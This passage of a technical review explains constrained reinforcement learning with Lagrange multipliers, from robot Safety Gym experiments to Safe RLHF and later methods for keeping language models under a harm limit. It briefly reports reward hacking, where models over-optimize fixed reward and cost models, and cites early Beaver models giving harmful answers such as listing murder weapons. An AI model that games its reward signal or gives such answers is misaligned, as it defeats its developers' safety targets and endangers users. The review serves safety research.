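5. Several gradient steps make actions with positive scores more likely and actions with negative scores less likely. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one round.
6. The value networks train on the new data, and the next round begins.

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. With λ = 0.5, its score is 1.5/1.5 = 1, so the action becomes more likely. Raising λ to 3 lowers the score to −1/4, which makes the action less likely.

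Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the updates under control without changing which policy is best for a given λ. If the sum weren't divided, a large λ would multiply the cost term and could change the network's parameters too much in one round, which Stooke and colleagues warn can destabilize learning. The division makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1, so each has half the weight at λ = 1, and cost has 90% at λ = 9.

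Implementations differ in how they update λ. The open-source library SafePO starts λ at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035, according to its documentation page *Lagrangian Methods*. If the average cost is 50 and the limit is 25, the plain update would raise λ by 0.035 × 25 = 0.875. But SafePO uses the Adam optimizer, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The first step is therefore about 0.035 whether the excess is 25 or 2.5. This makes λ change smoothly, but also makes it less responsive to the size of a violation.

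### Constrained policy optimization

The main alternative at the time was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues had proposed in 2017. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that stay close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the limit. Solving this problem yields a new penalty weight each time, so no multiplier carries over between updates. In theory, every policy during training comes close to meeting the limit.

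In Ray and colleagues' experiments, CPO earned much more reward than the Lagrangian methods but mostly failed to meet the cost limit. The table scales each result so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's cost exceeds 25. TRPO is an older relative of PPO that explicitly limits how far each update moves the policy.

| Algorithm | Reward, all 18 environments | Excess cost, all 18 | Reward, Doggo only | Excess cost, Doggo only |
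|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.00 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

Ray and colleagues note that this contradicts the 2017 results, and they attribute the discrepancy to approximation errors in CPO, which estimates a new policy's cost from data gathered with the old one. The Lagrangian methods also approximate, but they adjust their multiplier, λ, based on measured cost. If an estimate is too optimistic, the violation persists and λ keeps rising until the cost falls, whereas CPO can repeat the same error at every update.

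The comparison is limited because Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand, ran each one three times per environment and left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO experiments had used. The Doggo results also show that a robot can satisfy its cost limit without learning to do its tasks. PPO-Lagrangian kept Doggo's cost close to the limit, but Doggo earned essentially no reward. The same robot learned to walk and complete its tasks when trained without a constraint.

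### A quarter-cycle behind

Scores from the end of training don't show how the cost changed during training. Stooke and colleagues made the first close study of this in deep reinforcement learning. They found that in most of the Safety Gym environments, the cost either oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly. In DoggoButton1, with a cost limit of 200, the cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, and the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

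The update rule causes the lag. As in the earlier choice between policies A and B, λ peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the limit, and it is lowest just as a new violation begins. Control engineers call a rule that responds to accumulated error "integral control", and a quarter-cycle lag is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

The swings depended on the multiplier's learning rate, which Stooke and colleagues call K_I. In DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, raising K_I made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared. In the earlier spring example, a faster multiplier made the swings shorter but larger. The starting point may explain the difference. The spring started far outside the limit, while a robot that can barely walk may begin with a low cost and cross the limit only as it learns to earn reward. If the spring instead starts at the limit (x = 1) with λ = 0,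 the worst violation falls from 0.55 for α = 1 to 0.36 for α = 4, because the faster multiplier stops the drift sooner.

However, a fast multiplier reduces the reward. In DoggoButton1, K_I = 0.1 removed the cost oscillations but led to lower reward than K_I = 0.001. Over the first 500 rounds, the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes. Some updates therefore trained the robot almost entirely to earn reward and others almost entirely to avoid cost, so it made less progress on the task.

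### Three terms instead of one

PID control, short for proportional–integral–derivative control, is a standard engineering method that adds two terms to the integral one. In the version by Stooke and colleagues, each round computes

Δ = J_C(π) − d,

I = max(0, previous I + Δ),

D = max(0, J_C(π) − previous J_C),

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D).

The integral term, K_I·I, is the ordinary multiplier, which accumulates past violations. The proportional term, K_P·Δ, depends only on the current violation and provides the extra damping in the spring analysis. The derivative term, K_D·D, responds to rising cost and can act before the cost reaches the limit. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it doesn't slow improvement.

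For example, take a limit of 25, K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01, K_D = 0.1 and a stored I of 100. If the cost rises from 30 to 35, the proportional, integral and derivative terms are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.5, so λ = 2.6. If the cost then falls to 28, the terms are 0.3, 1.13 and 0, so λ drops to 1.43. With the integral term alone, λ would have risen from 1.10 to 1.13 even though the cost fell.

The integral term is still necessary. With only the proportional term, λ would be zero whenever the cost was exactly at the limit, so the policy would have to break the limit to face any penalty. If the task needed λ = 2 and K_P was 0.1, the cost would settle 20 above the limit.

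In DoggoGoal2, adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.25 or K_P = 1 reduced most oscillations to the level of random noise for K_I above 0.0001. Reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1, so a wide range of settings worked. In DoggoButton1, K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Stooke and colleagues also totaled the violations during training in four environments, averaging four runs per setting. The proportional term reduced this total in all four when K_I was below 0.1. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in DoggoButton1. In PointGoal1, where they raised the limit from 10 to 35 partway through training, it made the agent approach the new limit more gradually.

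These settings don't carry over automatically to other tasks, because the right λ depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is ten times larger, λ has to be ten times larger too. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that λ = 1 gives reward and cost equal influence. With this correction, learning in PointGoal1 was nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

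### Eight tasks and no consistent winner

A larger comparison was less favorable to PID control. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested the ordinary gradient update and PID control on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They concluded that PID control could reduce oscillation but was sensitive to its settings and not consistently better. Their March 2026 revision added four speed-limit tasks. For each of two cost limits per task, they compared both methods with the best fixed multiplier from the search described earlier. In all, the experiments took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 hours of processor-core time.

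The best method varied between tasks, and between limits on the same task. In PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, no method met the limit on average. Results also varied so much between runs that a method could meet the limit on average while some of its runs violated it. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

They recommend testing at several limits because the amount of reward given up for safety can change abruptly. A ranking made at one limit may therefore not hold at another. In their circling task, tightening the limit below a cost of about 20 sharply reduced the attainable reward, while loosening it above 20 added little.

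In PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, the gradient update reached a reward of 6.62 and a cost of 9.06, while PID control reached a reward of 22.34 and a cost of 27.47. PID control's higher reward doesn't count as a success because its policy incurred almost three times the allowed cost. This outcome is unsurprising given the PID settings.

Spoor and colleagues set both K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero. With a cost of 27.47 and a limit of 10, the proportional term adds less than 0.002 to λ, and the integral term grows by the same amount at each update. Their λ started at 1, while the best fixed multiplier for this task and limit was 4.67. Training lasted 35 million steps, or 1,750 epochs of 20,000 steps each. If λ changed once per epoch, as it does in SafePO, the cost would have had to average 21 above the limit throughout training for λ to reach 4.67. The gradient update had a step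 size of 0.035, 350 times K_I.

Stooke and colleagues used K_P values of 0.25 and 1. They divided costs by 10, so these correspond to 0.025 and 0.1 per unit of original cost, or 250 and 1,000 times the value that Spoor and colleagues used. The comparison is approximate because Spoor and colleagues always applied the gradient correction for reward scale, while Stooke and colleagues mostly didn't. Still, Spoor and colleagues tested PID control with almost none of the proportional term that had damped the oscillations in the earlier study. Their results show that PID control can fail badly with unsuitable settings, but provide little evidence about how well it works when tuned.

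Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one PID configuration, which they describe as the most common in practice. If it is, other comparisons that used it may also underestimate the method.

The paper's 2025 version also discusses whether stability during training matters if developers can deploy the best policy they saved along the way. That approach is reasonable in a simulator, provided that they check the chosen policy's cost on new episodes, since a policy may look safe in one noisy measurement by luck. The approach doesn't help a robot that trains in the real world.

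### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier controls only the average cost of an episode, and it gives cost the same weight in every state, meaning every situation the robot can be in. A stricter requirement limits the expected future cost from each state, so each state needs its own multiplier. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, so developers train a second neural network to predict the multiplier λ(x) for any state x.

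Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why using a network to set the multiplier for each state makes oscillation worse. Each state's multiplier still lags behind the policy, and states now also affect one another because they share the network's weights. Raising the multiplier at a hazard can therefore raise it in safe places nearby.

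A network with a single weight w shows the effect. Its output is the multiplier, which is w at a dangerous state A and 0.9w at a nearby safe state B. Suppose w is 1, and the expected cost is 1 above the limit at A and 0.2 below it at B. With a step size of 1, separate multipliers would move from 1 to 2 at A and from 0.9 to 0.7 at B. Gradient ascent on the shared weight instead adds 1 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 to w. The multiplier then rises only to 1.82 at A, and it rises to 1.64 at B when it should fall.

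The training data also changes with the policy. Once the robot avoids a hazard, its recent experience contains few examples of that hazard. Updates for other states can then erase the high penalty there, and the robot may return to the hazard.

Zhang and colleagues make two changes. First, they add a quadratic penalty on violations, as in the augmented Lagrangian method, so the policy faces a stronger penalty at once instead of waiting for the multiplier network to catch up. The penalty's strength, ρ, grows by 1% at a time while violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5. Second, they train the multiplier network by regression, which means fitting it to target values. If F(x) is the expected future cost from state x minus the allowed amount, the target is

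target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

and training minimizes the average squared difference between the network's output and the target.

The first regression step moves the weights in nearly the same direction as gradient ascent. Regression helps in later steps, if the targets stay fixed while the network fits them. In the example, with ρ = 1, the targets are 2 at A and 0.7 at B. Once the multiplier at B rises above 0.7, regression pushes it back down. A single weight can't match both targets, but a larger network can. Zhang and colleagues update the multipliers only once every 200 policy updates, taking five small steps each time.

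Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 4 million steps each. All the Lagrangian methods they compared used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience. A single multiplier and a network trained by gradient ascent both oscillated strongly. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method reduced the oscillations but often lowered the reward. The new method had the highest average reward after scaling for differences between tasks, with low safety cost and less variation. When they kept the quadratic penalty but replaced regression with gradient ascent, the oscillations grew and performance fell, so the penalty alone doesn't account for the improvement.

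In the Goal task, the trained multipliers also rose around obstacles as the robot moved faster, since it needed more room to brake. The network trained by gradient ascent assigned high risk almost everywhere at high speed.

These results don't guarantee safety for each state. The experiments allowed an expected discounted cost of 0.1 instead of zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, this permits a 10% chance of one unsafe step immediately, or one that is certain to happen about 230 steps later. The convergence proof also assumes that the multiplier network can represent the targets exactly, that reward is concave in the policy and that expected cost is convex in it. Zhang and colleagues make the last two assumptions because reinforcement learning is usually made convex by describing a policy in terms of how often it visits each state, and this method is hard to extend to a separate limit for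 every state.

### Penalties that start before the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, remove the separately updated multiplier and penalize the policy as it approaches the limit. They argue that an ordinary multiplier acts only after a violation. This is true early in training, when λ starts near zero, but later λ can stay positive even when the policy is below the limit, because past violations raised it. Their penalty depends only on the policy's current estimated cost, so it avoids the lag caused by past violations.

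Let g be the estimated cost minus the limit, so that g is negative when there is room to spare. The penalty is a logarithmic barrier that turns into a straight line close to the limit:

φ(g) = −(1/τ)·log(−g) if g ≤ −1/τ²,

φ(g) = τg − (1/τ)·log(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise.

The slope of this curve acts as the penalty per unit of cost. When the cost is s below its limit, the slope is 1/(τs) if s is at least 1/τ², and it stays at τ for any smaller s. For τ = 5, the slope is 0.2 at s = 1, 2 at s = 0.1, and 5 at s = 0.04 or less. The curve is a straight line where the slope is constant, so it gives a usable gradient even after a violation, whereas a pure logarithmic barrier becomes infinitely steep at the limit and is undefined beyond it.

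Because the ceiling is fixed, the agent can still benefit from a violation that earns more than τ in reward per unit of cost, as with any capped multiplier. A larger τ raises the ceiling and brings the solution closer to the best feasible one. Yang and colleagues prove that, with m constraints, the barrier contributes at most m/τ to the gap between the two. But a larger τ also weakens the penalty away from the limit, and in their tests it increased both reward and cost.

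The method also adds a bonus near the limit for actions that strongly affect cost, to encourage the robot to explore there. The formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that raises cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount. The barrier therefore has to keep the policy within the limit.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four running robots, with six runs each. They set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO policy. The table compares their method with TRPO-Lagrangian and gives 95% confidence intervals.

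| Robot | Cost limit | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost | Preemptive penalty: reward | Preemptive penalty: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,307 ± 164 | 259 ± 40 | 1,342 ± 59 | 239 ± 3 |
| Walker | 333 | 2,785 ± 543 | 295 ± 61 | 3,572 ± 271 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,444 ± 374 | 467 ± 110 | 3,752 ± 228 | 449 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,303 ± 1,634 | 515 ± 294 | 3,747 ± 167 | 432 ± 16 |

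The preemptive penalty kept the average cost below the limit for all four robots, and its costs varied much less than those of TRPO-Lagrangian. An older method with a logarithmic barrier earned more reward with Ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded the cost limit for both. An augmented Lagrangian method was about as steady as the preemptive penalty and exceeded the limit only for Walker, by 3, but it earned less reward with every robot. Yang and colleagues didn't include PID control in the comparison, so it's unclear whether penalizing the policy early works better than a well-damped multiplier.

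## Safe RLHF, a language model trained under a harm limit

No simulator can count the harm in a written answer the way Safety Gym's counts contacts with hazards, so Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, learned the cost from human judgments. They then trained a language model against a Lagrange multiplier. The Peking University team describes this work as the first combination of constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, partly because it gave both safe and harmful answers to the same prompts. Three rounds of training produced the models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

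### Separate judgments of help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, people judge which of two responses is better overall. That is hard to judge when a user asks how to become a serial killer and one response refuses while the other gives well-organized advice. Dai and colleagues instead had annotators first mark each response as safe or harmful, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The annotators then ranked the two responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In this example, the advice ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, so annotators don't have to weigh help against harm.

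Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. When the researchers inspected a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

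The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. A cost model trained only on harmlessness rankings could not be used to enforce a limit, because rankings determine only the differences between scores and leave the zero point arbitrary.

The safety labels fix the zero point. Let y_w be the more harmful response in a pair and y_l the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a probability. For each pair, the cost model C minimizes

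−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w·C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l·C(y_l)).

The first term raises the cost of the more harmful response relative to the other. The remaining terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, as if annotators had also compared each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary between harmful and safe. A cost of 2 then means an estimated 88% probability that the response is harmful, and a cost of −2 means 12%.

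A model trained on the first round's data without the safety labels predicted rankings with 69.5% accuracy and safety labels with 55.4%, little better than guessing. The full cost model reached 74.5% on rankings and 95.6% on safety labels. Its accuracy on safety labels fell to about 85% in the second and third rounds, when the data included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

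### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues first state the requirement in its strict form: C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model might give. They then replace it with a limit on the expected cost,

J_C(π) = E[C(x, y)] ≤ d.

Safe RLHF does not use the strict form because guaranteeing the safety of all potential responses is "not straightforward using RL methods", which estimate averages from sampled responses. A language model also couldn't satisfy the strict form, since it normally gives every possible string of words, including harmful ones, some probability, however small.

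Safe RLHF introduced the adjustable limit d to control how often the model gives harmful responses. The control is indirect, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average. A limit well below zero leaves less room for this, and the later rounds used −3.

### Moving the model and the multiplier

Each training step closely follows PPO-Lagrangian, the method from the Safety Gym experiments, except that the language model writes two responses to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score them. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 keeps the language model close to its version at the start of the round. An extra loss on Alpaca's original instruction data helps preserve its general abilities.

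The multiplier follows a different rule from the robots' version:

new λ = λ · exp(αλ(J_C(π) − d)),

where α is a step size and a moving average of recent costs stands in for J_C(π). The exponential keeps λ positive without any clipping. It also makes the speed of the multiplier depend on its size, because for small steps λ changes by about αλ² times the violation. Suppose α is 0.01, as in the first round, and the cost stays 2 above the limit. Then λ needs fewer than 50 updates to climb from 1 to 10, but about 450 to climb from 0.1 to 1. A multiplier that has sunk very low during a safe stretch will therefore respond slowly to a new violation, and the moving average adds a further delay.

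Dai and colleagues plot λ and the average cost for the first round only, over about 300 steps. They report that λ fell once the model met the limit, which avoided giving up helpfulness for safety that the limit didn't require. A plot of one round is weak evidence about stability, especially since they quadrupled α for the later rounds.

Dai and colleagues warn that continued training against the same reward and cost models easily leads to reward hacking. They therefore didn't automatically use the last version of each model, but compared versions saved at different steps and picked one that had trained enough without being over-optimized. To choose, they used a small human evaluation together with reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. They treated the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the Beaver models' quality is little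 evidence of whether the game would have settled if training had simply continued.

### Three rounds with attacks in between

Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that worked to its training set. Beaver-v1 declined to name the ideal murder weapon but then described several suitable ones. It also wrote a Python program that judged government officials by race, although it refused to make that judgment when asked directly. Beaver-v2 explained the advantages of restricting access to education. In the published examples, Beaver-v3 refused all of these requests.

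The mix of prompts and several training settings changed from round to round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Prompts from attacks | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labeled pairs of responses | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs in which both responses were harmful | 44% | 21% | 6% |
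| Cost limit d | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On a separate set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Many of these prompts were designed to elicit harmful responses, so neither figure applies to ordinary use.

Helpfulness improved too. Dai and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare the models' responses in pairs, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3, the human ratings rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. GPT-4's ratings rose by 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 means winning about 80%.

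In the third round, responses mainly gained reward, and most stayed harmless. A multiplier should have this effect once the model is within its limit.

### How much the game contributed

The drop from 53.08% to 2.45% reflects the combined effect of the whole pipeline. Every round used new prompts, new labels and newly trained reward and cost models, and the limit was stricter after the first round. Each round's KL penalty also used the previous round's model as its reference, so the model could end up further from Alpaca-7B than a single round would have allowed.

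A single round of the game on all the data, or three rounds with a fixed penalty weight, could have separated these effects. In the preprint of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) say they didn't run the single-round experiment, with the reward and cost models trained on all the data, because they needed the intermediate models to find new attacks. That explains why they collected the data in stages, but they could still have trained Alpaca-7B on the full set afterwards.

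Their smaller experiments give partial answers. In one, they collected a single overall preference for each pair of first-round responses and trained with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This changed both the labels and the algorithm, so we can't tell which mattered more. In another, they kept the constrained training but used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost. This was also much less effective at reducing harm, so the multiplier needs a cost that ranks responses well, not one that only sorts them into safe and unsafe.

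The comparison with fixed weights comes closest to isolating the effect of adjusting the multiplier during training. Dai and colleagues trained models to maximize r − νC, where r is the reward model's score and ν is a fixed weight, for seven values of ν. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favored helpfulness too heavily, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 favored harmlessness too heavily. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge.

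This result is weaker than it looks because the fixed weights tested included none between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The KL penalty may also have been relatively weaker in the fixed-weight runs. Safe RLHF divides the combined score by 1 + λ and includes the KL penalty in both reward and cost, so the penalty keeps its full weight after the division. The published formula for fixed weights has no such division. If the runs followed that formula, the score at ν = 2 would be three times as large relative to the KL penalty as in Safe RLHF at λ = 2, and the model could drift further from its reference model.

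### Solving for the policy at every price

Safe RLHF alternates between small updates to the model and small updates to λ. Multi-shot methods instead train the model almost to its optimum for the current λ before changing λ, so the measured harm reflects the effect of that λ rather than incomplete training. The drawback is that every change of λ requires another long stretch of training and a new batch of responses. Li and colleagues add that training a neural network is a non-convex problem, so even this longer training finds only an approximately optimal model.

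The KL penalty works like an entropy bonus, so full optimization no longer makes the policy jump between extremes as it did in the game between policies A and B. Li and colleagues give a small example with one prompt and two responses. Response A has a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, but the limit allows the model to choose A at most 30% of the time. The reference model also chooses A 30% of the time, and β is 0.05. As λ rises, the best policy's probability of choosing A falls steeply but continuously, from 76% at λ = 0.9 to 30% at λ = 1 and 5% at λ = 1.1.

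Some multi-shot methods also depart from the original problem. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that constrained DPO, one of these methods, omits the rule that λ can't be negative. If the model's harm is below the limit, λ can then fall below zero, and training rewards the model for being more harmful.

### Removing the policy from the game

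Huang and colleagues avoid the repeated training because the best policy for each λ has a formula. Write s(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(C(x, y) − d) for the combined score of a response. The best policy is

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(s(x, y)/β) over the reference model's responses to x. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

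The formula follows from rewriting the objective for a single prompt. Substituting the definition of π_λ into the KL divergence gives

E_π[s] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is π = π_λ, which gives a value of β·log Z. This leaves only the λ player, who chooses the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes the average of β·log Z(x) over prompts. This average, called the dual function, is convex and has only one unknown for each safety requirement. Huang and colleagues call the approach one-shot because the language model needs training only once, after λ is known.

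To find λ, they drew 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the reward and cost models released with Beaver-v1. They could try a new λ without generating more text by reweighting the stored responses by exp(s/β). They then fixed λ and trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. They used simulated preferences instead of human ones, and these favored the response with the higher r − λC.

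A second version of the method needs no reward or cost model. It first trains one language model for helpfulness and another for safety, and uses the change in each model's log-probabilities as a score. This version did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the two preliminary models.

The closed form rests on several assumptions:

- The policy can take any probability distribution for each prompt, independently of the others. A network shares its weights across all prompts, and Huang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.
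- Slater's condition holds, and the safety scores are bounded.
- The reward and cost models are accurate. If they aren't, the true limit may fail by an amount proportional to the cost model's error, and the bound on this amount loosens as the policy moves away from the reference.

Z(x) is also hard to estimate from samples. At β = 0.1, the value used in these experiments, a response that scores 1 point higher than another counts about 22,000 times as much, so a few of the 128 responses can dominate the estimate. Huang and colleagues found that with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the calculated λ tended to be too high, especially for strict limits.

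They state their limits as a required gain in average safety score over Alpaca-7B, where the safety score is the cost with its sign reversed. The table compares the gain the calculation predicted for each λ with the trained model's actual gain.

| λ | Predicted gain in safety score | Measured gain, 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
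| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the interval, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. At λ = 2, the prediction is at the very top of the interval, so that model probably fell a little short of its target. The cost model that scored responses during training also produced these measurements, so they test the optimization and not whether people would find the responses safer. Huang and colleagues report that, with GPT-4 as the judge, their method was the safest at any given level of helpfulness among the methods they compared, which included Beaver-v1.

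Each model took about 15 hours to train on a single graphics processor. Huang and colleagues guessed that Safe RLHF would need 40 to 60 hours. Dai and colleagues report that each round took 10 to 20 hours on a server with eight more powerful processors, or 80 to 160 processor-hours, though they used a larger dataset.

A fixed λ can't oscillate, but it also can't increase the penalty if the trained network ends up over the limit. Li and colleagues raise a related objection to one-shot methods, which is that a real network may be unable to reach the policy in the formula. The table suggests that the gap between the network and that policy was small for one safety requirement and one 7-billion-parameter model.

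The closed form also weakens the case against fixed weights. In the example of the shortcut and the detour, even the correct weight did not determine the policy, but with a KL penalty each weight has exactly one best policy. In theory, then, a well-chosen fixed weight does as well as the full game. Safe RLHF's advantage over seven fixed weights is more likely to come from the difficulty of finding the right weight, or from differences in the training process, than from a solution that no fixed weight could reach.

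### Optimistic updates for language models

Li and colleagues keep both players but try to make the final model converge without solving for the policy at every step. In each round, the policy and the multiplier first take a trial step, each based on the other's previous trial position. Both then return to where they started the round and take the real step, each based on the other's new trial position.

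Their strongest theorem covers an idealized policy that can take any probability distribution. It assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least p_min > 0. Then a bound on how far the final policy and multiplier are from the saddle point shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 each round.

For a policy with trainable parameters, the theorem guarantees only that the iterates approach a neighborhood of the solution at the same rate. They may not get any closer. The size of the neighborhood depends on p_min and on the error in each policy update, and the bound multiplies the resulting gap by up to 2/(1 − ρ), which is 200 if ρ is 0.99. If a language model's response has 100 words and each could be any of 1,000, there are 10^300 possible responses, so p_min can be at most 10^(−300). A bound that depends on such a small number may be uninformative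 for a real chatbot.

In the example with responses A and B, Li and colleagues set both players' step sizes to 0.6. The standard method kept oscillating, while the optimistic one converged. The KL penalty damps the oscillation, but not enough to stop it. Near the solution, each round of simultaneous updates multiplies the distance from the solution by about √(1 − 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.6² × 0.21) ≈ 1.02, where 0.05 is β and 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, the sensitivity of A's probability to the policy's parameter. The standard method would spiral inward if the multiplier's step size were below 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24, or if the multiplier responded to the updated policy, as it does in Safe RLHF.

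They also ran a test on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Beaver-v1, using a simpler method than the one in the theorems. The policy was trained with ordinary PPO-style updates, and only the multiplier was updated optimistically, through log λ. The optimistic run ended within the safety limit with competitive reward, while the standard method's safety had deteriorated by the end. On test prompts, the optimistic model scored higher on average for both helpfulness and safety.

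Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Their learning rate for the policy was about 5 times Safe RLHF's, and their step size for the multiplier was 12 to 50 times as large. The test shows that a language model and its multiplier can destabilize each other, and that an optimistic multiplier can help when they do, but it doesn't show that the problem arises at Safe RLHF's settings. Huang and colleagues also cite instability as a reason to avoid the two-player method, but their experiments don't measure it.

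## Limits met on average while single responses stay unsafe

Suppose a model answers two prompts, and the cost model scores one response −10 and the other +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a cost limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. The very safe response offsets the harmful one, an effect that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

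A limit on the average cost does not cap the share of unsafe responses. Suppose positive costs mark unsafe responses and the limit is zero. If nine responses in ten score +10 and the other scores −90, the average is exactly zero, so the limit is met although 90% of responses are unsafe. Training with a multiplier λ also does not prioritize fixing harmful responses. It scores each response as its reward minus λ times its cost, so lowering a safe response's cost from −10 to −15 raises the score as much as lowering an unsafe response's cost from +5 to 0. Once the average is under the limit, λ falls and training puts more weight on helpfulness.

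### A model that starts within the limit

Peng and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B, the chatbot that Safe RLHF started from. They assembled three sets of prompts, one where Alpaca's average cost was above zero, one where it was close to zero and one where it was below zero. In the below-zero set, nearly half of Alpaca's responses were unsafe even though the model already met the limit. They then trained Alpaca with Safe RLHF and with their own method, five times each, in batches of 128 responses.

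On the below-zero set, about a third of each batch was still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training, compared with only a few responses for their method. They chose the prompts to create this situation, so the experiment shows that compensation can happen, but not how common it is. On their main test set, Alpaca's average cost was 6.24, which an ordinary multiplier would have pushed training to reduce.

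### Counting only the positive costs

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, replaces each cost with max(0, C), so that a safe response counts as zero however safe it is. The policy maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − λ·E[max(0, C(x, y))] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

In the two-prompt example, the average of the positive costs is 2.5, and the response at −10 can't reduce it. A small average also limits how many responses are badly unsafe. If the average is 0.5, at most 10% of responses can have a cost of 5 or more.

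The penalty weight follows the rule

new λ = min(λ_max, λ + α·E[max(0, C)]).

Since the average of the positive costs is never negative, λ never falls. Peng and colleagues stress that λ isn't an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. No policy can bring this average below zero, so no policy satisfies the constraint strictly, and Slater's condition fails. A language model also gives every harmful string some small probability, which keeps the average above zero, so λ would tend to grow forever without the cap. Because λ can only rise, it can't oscillate as the robots' multipliers did, but it also can't come back down if training makes the model overcautious.

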